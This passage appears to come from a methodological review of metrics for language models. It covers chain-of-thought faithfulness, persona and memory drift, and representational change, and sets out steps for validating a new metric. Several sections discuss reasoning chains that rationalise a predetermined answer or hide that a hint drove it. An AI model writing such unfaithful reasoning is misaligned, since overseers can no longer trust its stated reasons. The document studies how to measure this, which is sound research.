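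This is stronger evidence than a correlation across existing chains. Two metrics can correlate because both give high scores on hard questions, where models need to write their reasoning down. Here the best and worst chains answer the same question, so difficulty can't distinguish them. The training also changes the scores on purpose, as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, instead of relying on existing variation.

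Among the four metrics that alter the chain, training on one improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. About 36 of 72 would have improved by chance, so the metrics have only a little in common. For Gemma3-4B on OpenBookQA, the count was 13 of 24, close to the 12 expected by chance.

The totals also hide large differences between metrics. When Sun and colleagues trained on another of the four metrics, early answering and filler tokens each improved in 28 of 36 cases, added mistakes in 21 and paraphrase in 19. Early answering and filler tokens may be near duplicates, since both are based on the model's answer after the chain is removed. On LogiQA, the untrained models' averages on the two metrics differed by no more than about 0.002 where the paper reports enough decimals to compare them. Similar averages do not prove that the metrics rank individual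 chains alike, but anyone reporting both as independent evidence would need to check whether they do.

Scores on the paraphrase and added-mistakes metrics can move in opposite directions. Training on added mistakes made the paraphrase score worse in all six OpenBookQA runs and in two of the six LogiQA runs. Sun and colleagues suggest that answers score better on paraphrase when they stay the same, but better on the other three metrics when they change. A model that ignored its chain would score about 0 on all four, which is ideal for paraphrase but counts as unfaithful on the others. When Sun and colleagues merged pairs of trained Llama models, all six merged models did better than the original on the other three metrics and worse on paraphrase. The training seems to have made answers more sensitive to the text in general, including its wording.

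Results across the two families were better. Training on a metric that alters the chain improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. Training on the unlearning score improved the other metrics in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. Sun and colleagues conclude that the unlearning score is the more reliable target. But the LogiQA count omits one weak Llama run in which four of the five other metrics got worse, while the 40 of 48 includes the corresponding Llama runs. With that run restored, training on the unlearning score improved the other metrics in 48 of 60 cases (80%), compared with 40 of 48 (83%) in the other direction. The unlearning score keeps a smaller advantage on the four metrics that alter the chain. Training on it improved them in 36 of 48 cases (75%), compared with 96 of 144 (67%) for training on another of the four.

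Gains can also spread between metrics for reasons unrelated to faithfulness:

- Training may make a model more confident. If the probability of its answer rises from 0.70 to 0.85 with the full chain and stays at 0.50 with an altered one, the score rises from 0.20 to 0.35. Early answering, added mistakes and filler tokens would all rise together. Confidence is a poor explanation for gains in the unlearning score, however, because a more confident answer should be harder to change.
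- Training may make a model better at the task. Accuracy rose in every OpenBookQA run, by an average of 6 to 8 percentage points. But it barely changed on average on LogiQA, where gains spread more often, so accuracy can't be the whole explanation.
- Chains might become longer, but Sun and colleagues found little change in length.

A control model trained on randomly chosen chains would show how much of the improvement comes from the training itself. This control matters because the changes are small. Averaged over all metrics, scores rose by 0.013 when models learned to imitate the best chains and by 0.020 when they learned to prefer the best chains to the worst.

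### Models and chains with a known difference

Another test, which psychologists call a known-groups test, compares cases that should differ on the construct. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava created such cases by editing the information stored in models. Suppose one copy of a model is edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation that she is a researcher is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. A useful metric should give the faithful explanation the higher score more often than random scoring would, which is half the time.

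The table gives the share of pairs that each metric ordered correctly on two of the four tasks, for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B.

| Metric | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Added mistakes | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Paraphrase | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
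| CC-SHAP | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

On facts, the filler-tokens metric had the best result for Qwen and one of the worst for Gemma. The formula helps explain the difference. Replacing either explanation with dots leaves almost the same text, so the comparison mostly depends on which explanation makes the model more confident in its answer. For Gemma, that was usually the unfaithful one. Paraphrase was the most consistent metric, but it was only slightly better than guessing.

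Some of the paper's lower scores arise because its formula counts a tie as a failure. A metric that gives only yes-or-no verdicts therefore scores 0 whenever it gives both explanations the same verdict. The yes-or-no version of filler tokens scored 0.008 on facts for Qwen, compared with 0.82 for the continuous version. The 0.5 baseline does not apply to metrics with many ties. The test also depends on editing the model successfully. On a third task, based on analogies, fewer than half of the supposedly faithful explanations were the more probable ones under the edited model, so its labels are doubtful.

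Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, designed tasks in which the output reveals which intermediate computations must have taken place. This let them label the faithfulness of 3,066 chains from 10 models without editing. Most metrics performed close to chance. The best had an AUROC of 0.70 for whole chains, and a different metric was best for single steps, at 0.59. These labels come closer to ground truth than any based on how a chain reads. However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that such labels are tied to particular tasks, and the answer to an everyday question rarely reveals how a model must have reached it.

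Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, compared two existing models instead. They divide faithfulness into three properties. A chain is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if the prompt adds nothing further about the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. One of their metrics of necessity is:

KL-Nec = D_KL( P(answer | prompt, chain) ‖ P(answer | prompt) )

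D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here, the two distributions are over the model's answers when it can use its chain of thought and when it is prevented from using it. A larger value should mean that the answer depends more on the chain.

For the comparison, Jia and colleagues used science questions on which a hint had changed the answer. According to four judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. These rates suggested that Qwen was the more faithful model, but it scored lower on KL-Nec. An entropy metric and two metrics based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to each part of the text, ranked Qwen as more faithful. Jia and colleagues concluded that KL-Nec is unreliable on its own and made the gradient metrics their main measures.

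That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. With only two models, a metric unrelated to faithfulness has an even chance of ranking them correctly. In addition, KL-Nec is meant to measure necessity, but the criterion, hint acknowledgment, is closest to completeness. Jia and colleagues describe the three properties as logically independent, so Qwen could acknowledge more hints and still depend less on its chain. The result does show that KL-Nec can't substitute for hint acknowledgment. Showing that it fails as a measure of necessity would require models whose answers are known to depend on their chains to different degrees.

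They found a separate problem with KL-DE, a related metric of completeness. In a model trained to repair code, KL-DE varied with the entropy of the answer in a way that shortcuts through the prompt did not explain. Models that differ in certainty could therefore differ in KL-DE even if they are equally faithful.

### Labels from experts

The labels in FaithCoT-Bench come from two experts, who read more than 1,000 reasoning chains written by four models about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. Since they could not observe the models' internal reasoning, they looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps or reasoning that seemed to justify a predetermined answer. Kappa was between 0.81 and 0.97. But the annotators had already discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not resolve, so these figures don't show how well they agreed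 independently.

Shen and colleagues found that judge models matched the labels best. The better judge had an average F1 of 0.62 over the 16 combinations of model and subject, compared with 0.45 for added mistakes, 0.41 for early answering and 0.40 for paraphrase. These last three metrics, which alter the chain, did about as well as a rule that flags every chain as unfaithful, which would score about 0.49 on the counts in the paper or 0.41 on the different counts in the released data.

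The judge's advantage comes partly from sharing a method with the expert annotators. Both read the text and look for signs of rationalisation, whereas early answering measures what happens when the text is missing. If a model wrote a fluent, complete chain that had no influence on its answer, both the annotators and the judge could miss it. Their agreement is good evidence that the judge recognises the signs in the guidelines, but weaker evidence that either can detect a hidden cause of the answer.

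The labels also correlate with whether the answer was correct. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* reanalysed 633 of the chains and found that a wrong answer alone predicted an unfaithful label with an AUROC of 0.696, better than any metric tested except a judge model, which reached 0.771. The annotators could plausibly see whether an answer was correct, so some of this association may come from how they labelled the chains. Across all the labelled chains, the judge's AUROC was 0.83 for those with correct answers and 0.68 for those with wrong ones, so its success did not come only from spotting wrong answers.

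A metric based on removing one step at a time did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.349. Among chains with correct answers, the average faithfulness score was 0.23 for those the experts considered honest and 0.41 for those they considered rationalisations. The paper's explanation, which matches the 17 × 6 example, is that a model that has solved a problem can recover the answer when a step is missing, but one that has written a justification for a given answer may not be able to. The metric also did worse than chance on a separate set of chains in which a hint had changed the answer, with AUROCs of 0.39 and 0.25 for two models. This result is not fully independent of the first, because the honest chains in that set all came from problems the models could solve unaided.

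### Faithfulness as several properties

One reply to these findings is that faithfulness is several properties, so we should expect its metrics to disagree. The research partly supports this. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) notes that studies differ in the evidence they use and in scope, with some examining the whole path from prompt to answer and others the links between steps. Jia and colleagues' three properties can also vary separately. On this view, a low correlation between hint acknowledgment and early answering is not a failure of convergent validity, because the two metrics measure different properties.

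Internal measurements support the same conclusion. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split a model's hidden state into features and compared those active when it answered directly with those active after it had written a chain of thought. They then removed the shared features and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Chains with above-median overlap had an above-median drop 54% of the time, against 50% expected by chance, so two states can share many features without those features having much effect on the answer.

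The reply explains why metrics of different properties disagree, but each property then needs its own evidence. Early answering and added mistakes are both supposed to measure whether the answer depends on the chain, so they should agree, but gains carried over to added mistakes in only 21 of 36 cases. The reply also doesn't explain why metrics perform close to chance on chains with a known difference, unless that difference is in a property the metrics weren't meant to measure. In that case, the metrics' makers need to say which property they meant.

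A single published figure is not a reliable measure of how faithful a model is. Yanda Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, while Young's pipeline gives 94.8% and the Claude judge gives 74.8%. The prompts and model versions differed, so the classifiers can't account for the whole spread. But the 39% also came from a classifier based on Claude Sonnet, so similar judges produced figures 36 percentage points apart for nominally the same property.

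Young recommends reporting a range across classifiers, such as 69.7% to 82.6%. The range shows that the choice of classifier matters, but it is not a margin of error. If one end measures mention and the other stated dependence, no true value lies between them, and their average would measure neither. A narrower claim is easier to defend, such as that the pipeline found a reference to the hint in 94.8% of the DeepSeek-R1 chains whose answers had switched, on those questions and with that mix of hints. Readers can check that claim without defining faithfulness, and it leaves open whether the hint, the written steps or something else produced the answer.

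## Metrics for drift

Drift is a change in a model's behaviour or internal representations relative to a baseline, over time, turns or conditions. Like many faithfulness metrics, drift metrics compare a model's answers under two conditions, such as with and without a hint, but they treat the size of the difference as the result. Researchers use the word "drift" for at least four kinds of change, not all of which make a model unreliable.

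| What changes | Baseline | When the change suggests unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to one prompt | Other runs of the same prompt | When the runs differ in content and not just in wording |
| The model's persona | Answers before the conversation, or after meaningless text | When the user needs the persona, or other instructions fail too |
| Reasoning after personal information enters memory | Reasoning about the same question without it | When the information is irrelevant to the question |
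| Internal representations | The same model before an update or damage | When performance also falls |

The DRIFT probe, from the research on benchmark confounds, detects hallucinations and does not measure drift. A low score on a drift metric is not evidence of accuracy, and neither is low semantic entropy.

### Variation between runs

In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) ran each prompt 20 or 30 times on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of 0, where runs should be identical, the number of distinct outputs was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama. At a temperature of 0.7, it was 99% for both models. Some of the variation at a temperature of 0 can come from the servers and software that run a model.

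Nicholson also measured word overlap:

overlap = distinct words in both answers / distinct words in either answer

Suppose a model answers "The bridge opened in 1932". If the next run gives "The bridge opened in 1934", the two answers share 4 of 6 distinct words, an overlap of 0.67. If it gives "It was opened in 1932", they share 3 of 7, an overlap of 0.43. The harmless rephrasing therefore counts as more drift than the changed date. Nicholson acknowledges that word overlap can overstate drift in this way, which contradicts Nicholson's description of it as a conservative lower bound.

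The share of distinct outputs can understate how often runs disagree. If 30 runs split evenly between two answers, the share is 2/30, or 0.07, but two runs would disagree about half the time. Nicholson's claim that the share approximates the chance that a second run gives a new answer fails in this case. The share is also close to NumSet, an uncertainty score that counts groups of answers with the same meaning, except that the share counts different wordings and divides by the number of runs. Treating "drift" and "uncertainty" as separate findings would therefore risk the jangle fallacy.

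### Why a drift score needs a noise floor

Because answers vary between runs, there will be some measured distance between two conditions even if the change of condition had no effect. The noise floor is the distance between two runs of the unchanged condition. In the following invented example, researchers ask two models a question before and after a long conversation and measure the cosine distance between embeddings of the answers.

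| Invented average distances | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation against after it | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Two runs before it (the noise floor) | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Two runs after it | 0.28 | 0.05 |

Before the noise floor is subtracted, model A seems to have drifted about twice as far as model B. Subtracting each model's noise floor leaves 0.04 for A and 0.11 for B, which reverses the order because most of A's distance was ordinary variation between runs.

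The remaining distance can include an increase in variation as well as a shift in the typical answer. To isolate the shift, researchers can subtract the average of the two same-condition distances:

shift = distance between conditions − average distance within conditions

This gives 0.03 for A and 0.10 for B. For cosine distance and independent runs, the result equals half the squared distance between the average embeddings, with each embedding scaled to length 1 before averaging. Subtracting the floor may not give such a simple result for other distance measures, but they still need one.

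### Assigned and default personas

In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) simulated conversations between a model playing a client with an assigned persona, such as an anxious student, and a second model that responds. They asked the client about its values, way of coping and motivation before and during the conversation. Their drift score is the cosine distance between the embeddings of each later answer and the first one.

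They argue that a model that loses its persona will answer these questions differently, so the distance will rise. This assumes that paraphrasing an answer changes its embedding very little. The argument also doesn't establish that a rise in distance means the persona has gone. A client who has just received advice about stress might reasonably describe a new way of coping. One of the questions is about what guides the client's decisions "in this situation", and the conversation may have changed the situation.

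Luo and Laban used the drift score to test a format in which each model sees its own turns marked as its own. The format reduced drift by 0.006 to 0.042, depending on the model and the question. Human annotators also checked for a related failure called echoing, in which a model takes on its partner's role. When GPT-4o mini played both parts, they found echoing in 82% of a sample of conversations with the ordinary format and in none with the new format. This supports the new format but validates the drift score only indirectly. A direct test would check whether conversations with echoing also had higher drift scores.

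These comparisons used a temperature of 0, but Nicholson's results suggest that GPT-4o mini's noise floor is above zero even then. If the floor is the same for both formats, subtracting one format's measured drift from the other's removes it. The floor remains in any estimate of how far a persona drifted in a single conversation.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, studied the default persona of models that had been working as coding agents. They copied the context of a real session at different points, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded it, so the question could not affect the session. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 3. When asked for a favourite programming language, a model scores 3 if it says that it has no preferences and 0 if it simply chooses Python. The drift score compares this rating with one obtained after meaningless filler text of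 the same length:

drift gap = average rating after filler − average rating after the real session

"Persona drift" therefore means nearly opposite things in the two studies. *SPASM* applies the term to a client that stops expressing feelings and begins to sound like an assistant, while *CONTEXTECHO* applies it to a model that stops sounding like a cautious assistant and expresses preferences.

On one session of 9,643 steps, the gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of 23 models. It was −0.05 for Claude Opus 4.1, which Ding and colleagues treat as an unexplained exception. But Opus averaged 0.88 after the filler, compared with 2.23 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so its score had little room to fall. A gap near zero can mean that a model kept the assistant persona or that it hardly showed that persona in either condition.

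### Checking a judge without a judge

Ding and colleagues checked the judge's ratings against six features that a program can compute from the text: hedging phrases, expressions such as "I prefer", commitment to a named item, dashes, paragraph breaks and length. They combined these features into the direction along which the answers varied most. The judge more often rated answers further along this direction as drifted.

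This agreement is better evidence than agreement between two scores from the same judge, because counting phrases and prompting a model are different methods. But some of the agreement is built in, because the judge's instructions define a drifted answer as a first-person claim without a hedge, and several of the features count those same things. The check therefore supports the claim that the judge follows its instructions, but it doesn't show that those instructions capture the loss of a persona.

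The researchers used factual questions such as "What is 7 times 8?" as a negative control, a test that should show no gap. The gap was exactly zero for 21 of 22 models. This rules out a general fall in ratings after a real session, but a model has little chance to express a preference when the answer is "56".

A comparison of two judges also showed how small samples can mislead. With one answer to each of five questions per condition, Haiku's gap was +0.80 according to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −0.20 according to GPT-5. With 25 answers to each question, the gaps were +0.90 and +0.82. For DeepSeek V3, both judges gave a gap of −1.00 on the small sample, but +0.44 and +0.54 on the larger one. They had agreed on the wrong sign because they rated the same few answers, some of which were affected by a faulty service, so agreement between judges doesn't show that a sample is representative.

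Some disagreement remained with more data. Across 57 sessions continued by Claude Sonnet 5, five judges' average gaps ranged from −0.116 to +0.166. A judge's general strictness cancels out of the gap, so the judges must have differed in how they treated the two kinds of answer. All five still put Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. The ranking is therefore better supported than any claim about how much Sonnet 5 drifts.

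The name also suggests gradual change, which the data do not support. Across the 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. Shuffled sessions and unrelated real sessions had similar effects. The metric seems to detect a response to realistic working context rather than the gradual loss of a persona.

A persona gap does not necessarily mean worse work. Ding and colleagues also asked models to write a single command with no introduction. The Anthropic models followed this instruction less often after a real session, while models from other companies mostly kept following it, even though many of them had clear persona gaps. Opus 4.1 had no persona gap on the main session, but across three sessions its compliance was 17.5 percentage points lower than after filler. Anyone who needs output in a fixed format should measure compliance directly.

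### Personal information in memory

Some chatbots store facts about a user and add them to later prompts. A change in the model's reasoning is desirable if those facts matter to the question. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 422 questions that have no single correct answer, and people checked that the user's attributes were irrelevant to each question. In one example about a workplace dispute, a model should not shift its focus from legal risk to emotional support just because the stored profile describes the user as young or disabled.

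A labelling model assigns each reasoning step to one of 11 value categories, such as security or emotional connection. This turns the reasoning into a sequence of categories, which Fang and colleagues compare with the sequence for the same question without the personal information. They use two distances. Dynamic time warping, or DTW, aligns the sequences without changing their order and counts mismatches:

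DTW score = fewest mismatches in any alignment / length of the longer sequence

The other distance, SRI, averages two parts. The first is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. The second compares how often each category occurs, regardless of order.

The study's controls are the most complete among these drift metrics. It measures a noise floor with nothing added to the prompt. Its negative control adds filler words, spaces or punctuation, and its positive control, which should produce a large effect, adds a major life event such as a bereavement. The table shows how far each control raised the scores above the noise floor.

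| Text added | Claude Sonnet 4.6, DTW | Claude Sonnet 4.6, SRI | Qwen3-4B, DTW | Qwen3-4B, SRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler, spaces or punctuation | 11.3% | 9.5% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Major life event | 77.8% | 51.1% | 23.2% | 17.8% |

None of the increases in the first row were statistically significant, but all of those in the second row were. Ten kinds of personal attribute, including age, occupation and disability, also raised both scores above the floor in all four models tested.

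These controls show that the scores change when meaningful text is added but not when empty text is added. Because the study's negative control contains no information, the controls cannot show whether the information has to be personal. A sentence about the weather in another city might also change the reasoning. Adding irrelevant facts of the same length that are not about the user would separate the two explanations, much as the unrelated sessions did in *CONTEXTECHO*.

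### Two distances from one set of labels

Fang and colleagues cite the agreement between DTW and SRI as evidence of convergent validity. The two scores ranked 14 conditions almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.985 for Sonnet and 0.937 for Qwen. But both are computed from the same sequences, which a single labelling model produced from the responses. If that model mislabels a remark about a user's disability as a concern about safety, both scores can rise even though the reasoning has not changed.

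The DTW and SRI formulas differ, so their results could have differed too. Suppose the original reasoning goes from protective to practical to social values. Replacing the last step with a personal value gives a DTW score of 0.33 and an SRI score of 0.46. Reversing the original order gives a DTW score of 0.67 and an SRI score of 0.33, so the reversal is the larger change under DTW and the smaller one under SRI. Their agreement in the study suggests that the ranking of conditions does not depend much on the formula. This agreement is mostly evidence of a shared method and gives little evidence about whether the labels capture the model's priorities. A stronger test would compare a distance based on these labels with people's direct judgements of whether the reasoning had changed.

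The labels are also noisy. When the same model labelled identical responses twice, its labels matched on just over 80% of the steps. In a five-step response, that means up to one changed label, which could produce a DTW score of 0.2 with no change in the text. Qwen3-4B's average score before any training to reduce drift was 0.242. Comparisons with the noise floor account for this labelling error, but the raw score does not.

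Rewarding Qwen for low drift scores reduced its DTW score from 0.242 to 0.239 or 0.235, depending on the reward. Adding a reward for laying out the reasoning in a set format lowered it further, to 0.229 or 0.224. Fang and colleagues conclude that the format helps reduce drift. The format might instead make steps easier to label consistently, which would also lower the noise floor. Remeasuring the noise floor after training would help distinguish these explanations.

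Human ratings provide a more independent check. Raters judged whether irrelevant personal information had distracted the models, and five of six comparisons showed less distraction after training. The exception was Phi-4-mini. Both versions of one training method lowered its DTW score, but its human ratings for avoiding distraction fell by 15.4 percentage points with that method. The DTW score can therefore improve while the problem it is meant to detect gets worse.

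### Changes in internal representations

A model's internal representations can change without a matching change in behaviour. Ding and colleagues pushed the hidden state of Qwen3 32B back towards a direction associated with its assistant persona. The internal measure recovered, but the judge's ratings of the model's behaviour did not. Across four doses, including zero, the two measures had a rank correlation of −0.80. The experiment covered only those doses and one layer, but it does not support using the internal measure in place of the behavioural one.

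Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, compared three measures of representational change:

- Shesha calculates the distances between all pairs of texts in each version of a model and subtracts the rank correlation between the two sets of distances from 1;
- CKA compares the overall pattern of similarities, giving most weight to the directions in which the representations vary most;
- Procrustes rotates one set of representations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference.

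Raju first compared 23 pairs of models, most of them a base model and a version trained to follow instructions. Raju measured an average change of 25.1% with Shesha and 12.9% with CKA, and describes Shesha as nearly twice as sensitive. But the two percentages are on different scales, so the larger one does not mean that Shesha detects change better. Instruction training is also supposed to change a model, so neither figure indicates unreliability.

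The two Pythia models provide an unplanned baseline because neither had instruction training. They differ in whether their training data contained duplicates. Shesha measured a change of 10.6% between them, slightly more than the 10.3% for the larger of two BLOOM models after instruction training. Retraining a model is a much bigger change than rerunning it, so 10.6% is not a noise floor in the usual sense, but it shows that a change of about 10% is not specific to instruction training.

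To test whether the measures predict accuracy loss, Raju damaged models, mainly by adding random noise. On 15 language models, the rank correlations with accuracy loss were 0.915 for Shesha, 0.912 for CKA and 0.903 for Procrustes. Much of this correlation is unsurprising, because more noise increases all three measures and reduces accuracy. The amount of noise might predict accuracy loss just as well. A better test would compare models at the same noise level and check whether those with larger measured changes lost more accuracy.

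Similar correlations with accuracy loss don't prove that the measures are redundant. If the three correlations come from the same observations, the correlation between Shesha and CKA could still be anywhere from 0.67 to 1. Raju's figures for the 23 pairs show some disagreement. Rank correlations calculated from those figures are about 0.76 between Shesha and CKA and 0.57 between Shesha and Procrustes. Procrustes was also lower than CKA in all 11 pairs with up to 1.1 billion parameters and higher in all 12 larger pairs, which suggests that model size or some difference in processing affects it. The measures may be nearly interchangeable for random damage but not for changes caused by training.

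Raju claims that some measures detect a change earlier than others. When the alarm was set at 5% for every measure, Shesha detected noise before CKA in 19 of 26 text-embedding models and tied with it in the other seven. The average scores show why using the same threshold for every measure is a problem.

| Noise level | Accuracy loss | Shesha | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0% | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.061 |
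| 0.10 | 0.4% | 0.054 | 0.039 | 0.154 |
| 0.20 | 2.8% | 0.208 | 0.171 | 0.315 |

On these averages, thresholds of 0.054, 0.039 and 0.154 would set off all three alarms at the same noise level. Procrustes has the earliest alarm of all, at 5%, but Raju treats this as a flaw because the alarm often goes off when accuracy has hardly changed. Its false-alarm rate was 44% in the text and 38.7% in a chart, compared with about 7% for Shesha. A higher threshold would also reduce those false alarms.

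A fair comparison sets each measure's threshold to produce the same rate of false alarms. Raju did this for small modifications to the models' parameters. At a false alarm rate of 5%, Shesha detected 90.2% of the harmful changes and Procrustes 85.4%. These percentages are consistent with 37 and 35 detections out of 41, so the difference may be only two cases. The AUROCs were 0.990 for Shesha, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA, which gives little reason to prefer any of them for this purpose.

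## How to test a proposed metric

Suppose a research group proposes a score called "knowledge strain" and claims that it rises when a model gives answers that go beyond its knowledge. The steps below are one way to test that claim. Their order matters because an early fault, such as a vague definition or biased labels, makes every later result hard to interpret.

| Step | Reason | Result that counts against the metric |
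|---|---|---|
| State the construct, the source of evidence, the unit and the denominator | A vague claim fits any result | Readers of the definition disagree about which answers should score high |
| Measure reliability over samples, seeds and judges | Noise hides both real differences and duplication | Reruns of one answer differ about as much as different answers do |
| Have people audit the labels | The metric and the labels may share a bias | Labelling errors are more common among high-scoring answers |
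| Run baselines that see only the length, only the question or only the answer text | A benchmark can give away its labels | A baseline predicts the labels as well as the metric does |
| Correlate the metric with existing ones | A new name may hide an old measure | The metric agrees best with scores that share its method, whatever their construct |
| Test incremental validity on held-out data | A good AUROC may repeat what other scores already supply | Adding the metric improves predictions no more than a second reading of an old score would |
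| Change the construct, then an irrelevant property | Correlations leave the cause open | The score responds more to the irrelevant change |
| Repeat on another dataset and another model | The first result may depend on the setting | The score reverses direction or falls behind the baselines |
| List the evidence still missing | Readers tend to assume that a name has support | The metric's name depends on evidence that is on the list |

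### Stating the claim

In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should begin with the claim they want to make and then work out what evidence it needs. Their example is driverless cars. A count of crashes can't show which company's cars are safer, because cars that drive more miles have more chances to crash. A study of Waymo's driverless cars included the distance driven, 7.14 million miles, so crashes could be counted per mile, but its comparison with human drivers still depended on where and in what conditions the cars drove.

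For knowledge strain, the claim might be that the score uses the probabilities of the tokens in an answer to measure how far the model lacks the facts it needs for that answer. It would also state that each answer gets one score and that the test covers every answer in which the model did not abstain. Writing down the claim forces the group to decide, before it sees the scores, whether answers that repeat popular misconceptions should score high. A model that has learned a falsehood lacks the true fact but may have no doubt about its answer.

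The psychologist Lin (not the Lin of the driving paper) recommends naming a measure after the behaviour it records until evidence supports a name that claims more. For example, Lin calls one measure "self-referential response consistency" rather than "LLM selfhood". Under that rule, the group would first call its metric something like "adjusted token improbability".

Lin also advises researchers to choose a few main comparisons in advance, correct for the number of tests, and disclose the prompts they tried and abandoned. If a group tries 20 independent versions of a worthless score, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

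### Reliability and labels

Lin divides a language model's reliability into consistency across reruns of the same prompt, consistency across prompts that differ only in wording, and stability across settings and model versions. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces only some of this variation. If a judge model helps to compute the score, researchers should also test whether the score changes with a different judge. They should check whether their software caches replies too, because returning a stored reply to a repeated query makes a score look perfectly reliable.

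Lin suggests repeating a measurement until its average is precise enough, such as within 0.2 points on a five-point scale. The number of runs this takes is roughly:

runs = (1.96 × standard deviation between runs / desired margin)²

A standard deviation of 0.5 requires about 24 runs, and a standard deviation of 1 requires about 96. Researchers can then estimate reliability, which they need for correcting correlations, as the variance between answers divided by the total variance. If the variance between answers is 4 and the variance between reruns is 1, reliability is 0.80.

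People need to read the labels. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, scored seven models on six properties of their reasoning. When they reran the experiments, they found two faults in their program that an AUROC would not have revealed. The program counted an answer as correct if a short reference answer appeared anywhere in it, so "5" matched "25" and option "D" matched the first letter of "drastic". It also compared whole texts to measure consistency, so a model that gave the same right answer in different words counted as inconsistent.

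Labeling errors that are unrelated to a score don't change the ranking of detectors, so an audit should look for errors that are related to it. Suppose people check 100 correct answers with high knowledge strain and 100 with low strain. If the labeling program wrongly rejected 15 of the first group and 5 of the second, the score and the labels probably share a bias. The difference of 10 percentage points has a 95% interval of about 2 to 18, so a much smaller audit could easily miss it.

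### Baselines and existing metrics

The metric should be compared with three baselines fitted to the same training examples: a token count, a classifier that uses only the text of the question, and a classifier that uses only the text of the answer. The metric has to beat the best of them on the data in question, because length, topic and style each accounted for most of a detector's performance in at least one case in the earlier experiments.

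A metric's own scoring rules can suggest further baselines. Şenol and colleagues measure "local logical coherence" by using an entailment model to check each sentence of a response against the next and counting the contradictions. A one-sentence response automatically gets a perfect score, though they warn that it may avoid reasoning altogether. Phi-2, the least accurate of the seven models, had the highest coherence, 0.86. Counting the sentences in its responses would show how much of that score comes from brevity.

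The table of correlations should compare the proposed metric with the strongest existing metric of the same kind, a metric that measures the same construct by a different method, and a metric that measures a different construct by the same method. Researchers also need to look for shared inputs or causes that could make two metrics correlate. In the study by Şenol and colleagues, correctness and consistency correlated at 0.928 across combinations of model and dataset. The program computes both from the same extracted answers, and a model that can answer a question correctly will tend to repeat that answer. To avoid counting one signal twice, Şenol and colleagues do not give both metrics a large weight in their overall score.

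### Incremental validity

To test whether a new metric adds anything to existing metrics and simple baselines, researchers split their questions into two sets, keeping questions about the same passage or topic in the same set. On the first set, they fit one statistical model that predicts errors from the existing scores and another that also uses the new score. They then compare the two models' AUROCs on the second set, because adding even random numbers to a model usually improves its fit to the first.

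Suppose the group tests knowledge strain on 1,000 held-out answers, half of them wrong. Knowledge strain has an AUROC of 0.78, and the sequence score, which adds up the improbability of the tokens, has an AUROC of 0.77. The two scores correlate at 0.85, and combining them gives an AUROC of 0.785.

Knowledge strain had the higher AUROC, but the gap is only half the margin of error, which is about 0.02 for a difference between two such similar scores. If both scores have a reliability of 0.90, correcting for noise also raises the correlation between them to 0.94.

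The gain from combining the two scores is no better evidence of a second construct. If both scores follow bell curves with equal spread among right and wrong answers, the best combination of two scores with these AUROCs and this correlation should reach an AUROC of about 0.787. Two noisy measurements of one quantity would produce the same pattern, because averaging them removes some of the noise. If the correlation were 0.30, the combination should reach about 0.846. So even a statistically significant gain doesn't show that the new score measures anything new.

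For a fair comparison, the old score also needs a second measurement. The group could reword each question, compute the probability of the same answer again, and average the two sequence scores. If that average also reaches 0.785, knowledge strain adds nothing beyond what rewording the question provides. On the evidence so far, knowledge strain is probably the sequence score under a new name, which would make it a case of the jangle fallacy.

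Some results would change that verdict. With a correlation of 0.85, the scores share 72% of their variance, and the other 28% may not all be noise. An AUROC is the average, over all errors, of the share of correct answers that score lower than the error. Suppose the model states 2.5% of its errors with great confidence, and the sequence score places each of these above only 20% of the correct answers. If adding knowledge strain raised that share to 80%, the overall AUROC would rise by 0.025 × 0.60, or 0.015, which is the entire gain from 0.77 to 0.785.

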